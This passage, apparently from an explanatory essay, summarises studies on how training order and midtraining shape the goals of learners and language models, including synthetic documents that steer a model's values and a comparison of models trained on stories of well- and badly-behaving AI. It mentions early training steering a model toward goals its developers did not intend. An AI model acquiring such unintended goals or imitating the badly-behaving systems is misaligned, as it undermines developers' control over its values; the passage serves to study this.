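The order of training can still determine what a learner ends up wanting. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 96 agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze and then, in a second stage, another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects to see which it preferred. After the second stage, agents still valued features of the first object, even when the second object did not share them.

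When the two objects did share a feature, the agents learned much less about the new feature. For example, an agent that learned to seek a black cross and then trained on a red cross came to value crosses more strongly but put little value on red. Reversing the order of training could change the agents' final preferences considerably. This resembles a drive that already gets the reward and so leaves little for a new goal to add. But Brown and Young studied learning within one agent, so their results do not show that selection across generations works the same way. Their agents also learned from pictures and had no concepts from pretraining.

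The most direct evidence about pretrained models comes from Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a language model on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. A liking for either affordable things or American things could explain these preferences. Before this stage, one copy had been trained on artificial documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for America.

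The first copy came to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both copies had presumably learned about prices and America in pretraining, so having the concepts first did not determine which value they acquired. That depended on an explanation connecting one concept to the behaviour. Since the documents worked equally well for either value, early learning could also steer a model towards a goal its developers did not intend.

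Training data that fit two traits can teach a model both. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters, and it learned to do both. When the training prompts told the model to use capitals, it later wrote in Spanish with almost no capitals if that instruction was absent. The training answers were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the prompts. Natural selection had no equivalent way to indicate which part of a successful forager's behaviour mattered.

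Early learning may also have little effect in the end. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers had one copy of a model read about 230,000 documents in which fictional AI systems behaved well, while another copy read about systems that behaved badly. Both copies were then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning. The first copy gave better answers to multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. On most tests of ordinary conversation the two scored about the same, and on agentic tasks neither differed significantly on average from a model that had read no such documents. These documents may have had less effect than those of Li and colleagues because they told stories about AI systems and did not explain the behaviour that came next in training.
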